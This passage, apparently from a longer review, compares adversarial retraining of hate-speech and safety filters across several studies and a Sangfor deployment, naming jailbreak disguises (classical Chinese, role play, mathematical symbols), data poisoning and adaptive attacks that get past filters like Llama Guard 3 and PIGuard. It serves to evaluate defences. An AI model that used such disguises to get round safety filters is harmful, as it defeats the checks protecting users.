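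*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) tested a hate-speech classifier in four rounds of about 10,000 texts each. Trained annotators wrote both hateful and harmless texts, so the classifier's errors include false alarms as well as missed hate speech.

| Round | Dinan and colleagues: attackers' average score out of 5 | Vidgen and colleagues: texts misclassified |
|---|---|---|
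| 1 | 4.56 | 54.7% |
| 2 | 2.56 | 34.3% |
| 3 | 1.60 | 27.8% |
| 4 | 2.89 (replies in a conversation) | 27.7% |

Retraining made both classifiers harder to fool, but Dinan and colleagues' attackers regained much of their success once they could write replies that were offensive only in context. How much they regained is uncertain, because an appendix reports that 77% of the messages in the conversation round got through, which would imply a score of about 4.7 rather than 2.89.

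The researchers also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who weren't trying to fool a classifier. A classifier trained on those messages scored an F1 of 0.42 on the messages written to fool classifiers, compared with 0.68 for the classifier retrained in rounds. Extra data alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although the test messages came from the same rounds as the retrained classifier's training data.

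Retraining lowered the attackers' scores but made the classifier worse on ordinary text, which an operator tracking only those scores would miss. Over the three rounds, F1 on Wikipedia comments fell from 0.83 to 0.78, and the share of flagged comments that were harmless rose from 15% to 29%.

Vidgen and colleagues' early rounds show that retraining can fit the last attack too closely. Training on the first round raised the classifier's F1 on held-back texts from that round from 0.45 to 0.90. On texts from the third and fourth rounds, the retrained classifier scored 0.63 and 0.61, no better than the original classifier's 0.66 and 0.61. Those scores rose to 0.77 and 0.75 only after training on the second round. That round introduced texts that annotators had changed just enough to reverse the correct label, which may have taught the classifier to rely less on individual words.

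The error rates in the table are hard to compare across rounds. The annotators became more skilled, which hides some of the classifier's improvement. But from the second round onwards, they wrote half of the texts without seeing the classifier's verdicts. This probably made those texts less effective, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

Accuracy on the HateCheck tests rose from 60% to 95%. The tests were not fully independent, because the researchers had given annotators a list of known weaknesses in the second round, and HateCheck tests similar ones. The work took 20 annotators four months, or about a month per round. At that pace, the 30-day spam campaign would be over before the first retrained filter was ready.

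### Six new versions of a filter in use

Sangfor retrains its filter much faster, using attacks found in real use. Between April and June 2026, the company identified 15 new threats, and its automated system produced an acceptable update for 14. The system failed twice on the remaining one, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff then took over.

The paper follows six of the threats through six versions. Three of the threats are disguises for familiar harmful requests, and the other three are kinds of harmful content the filter had not been trained to recognise. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

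| Threat | Original filter | Just before retraining on this threat | Just after | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

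Retraining after each attack worked here, but the filter stayed weak against each threat until it had trained on that threat. After five rounds on other threats, its score on mathematical symbols had risen by only 11 points. The sixth round, which trained it on those symbols, added another 28.

The filter kept what it had learned, probably because each version trains from the same starting model on the examples kept from all earlier rounds. Its average score on six general safety benchmarks rose slightly, from 85.3 to 86.8, whereas Dinan and colleagues' experiment showed losses. One difference is that about half of the examples written for each threat were harmless texts with the same disguise or subject, which makes the filter less likely to classify a text as harmful because of its disguise or subject alone.

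The paper also reports scores on attacks that the filter never trained on, which were other researchers' versions of the same three disguises. From the original filter to the final one, the scores rose from 74.8 to 94.0 for classical Chinese, from 82.2 to 97.1 for role play and from 71.5 to 92.4 for mathematical symbols. The filter therefore learned more than the wording of Sangfor's own examples, but these results cover only familiar kinds of attack written by new authors.

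Several of the researchers work for Sangfor, which chose the six threats and built most of the tests. A new version had to score at least 95 on its new threat before release, which partly explains the high scores just after retraining. Someone can poison the examples gathered from attackers by planting misleading ones to damage the retrained classifier, which is partly why Sangfor keeps a human check at the start of each round.

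### Testing against attackers who adapt

A test with fixed attacks measures how a defence handles texts whose writers had not seen it. Real attackers can see which messages get through and adapt. A retrained classifier looks better on a fixed test if the test repeats attacks from its training, and a normaliser does if the test uses only characters in its tables. An adaptive attacker looks for attacks that neither defence covers, as the security specialists did when Bitton and colleagues gave them the normaliser's code.

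An average over several fixed attacks can also understate how vulnerable a classifier is. The average attack on Khan and P's hardened classifier succeeded on 5% of texts, but the best of the 34 attacks succeeded on 58%.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested two defences for AI agents, including the filter Llama Guard 3, against attacks that change when they fail. It reports that a defence that stops a fixed attack almost every time can still fail in about a third of attempts once the attacker adapts.

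*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap for hidden instructions. Several defences, including the detector PIGuard, had low attack success rates on 420 fixed cases but rates of up to 50% under adaptive attack. The choice of cases may explain part of this gap, because the researchers ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, which they had selected as vulnerable.

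Sangfor's test sets were also fixed, so they do not show how long the final version would withstand people who study its verdicts. The experiments by Dinan and colleagues and by Vidgen and colleagues at least let attackers respond to each new classifier.

Spammers can undo the advantage of either defence in the 30-day example by adapting. If they find a gap in the preprocessing after 10 days and evasion returns to 60%, the total rises from 4,500 to 13,500. If they find a way past the retrained filter after 20 days, its total rises from 7,000 to 12,500.

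*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* recommends testing whether a classifier that keeps retraining in use recovers quickly after the data changes. For a spam filter, that would mean counting every evasion from the first altered message until the evasion rate falls again, including those before anyone noticed the attack.
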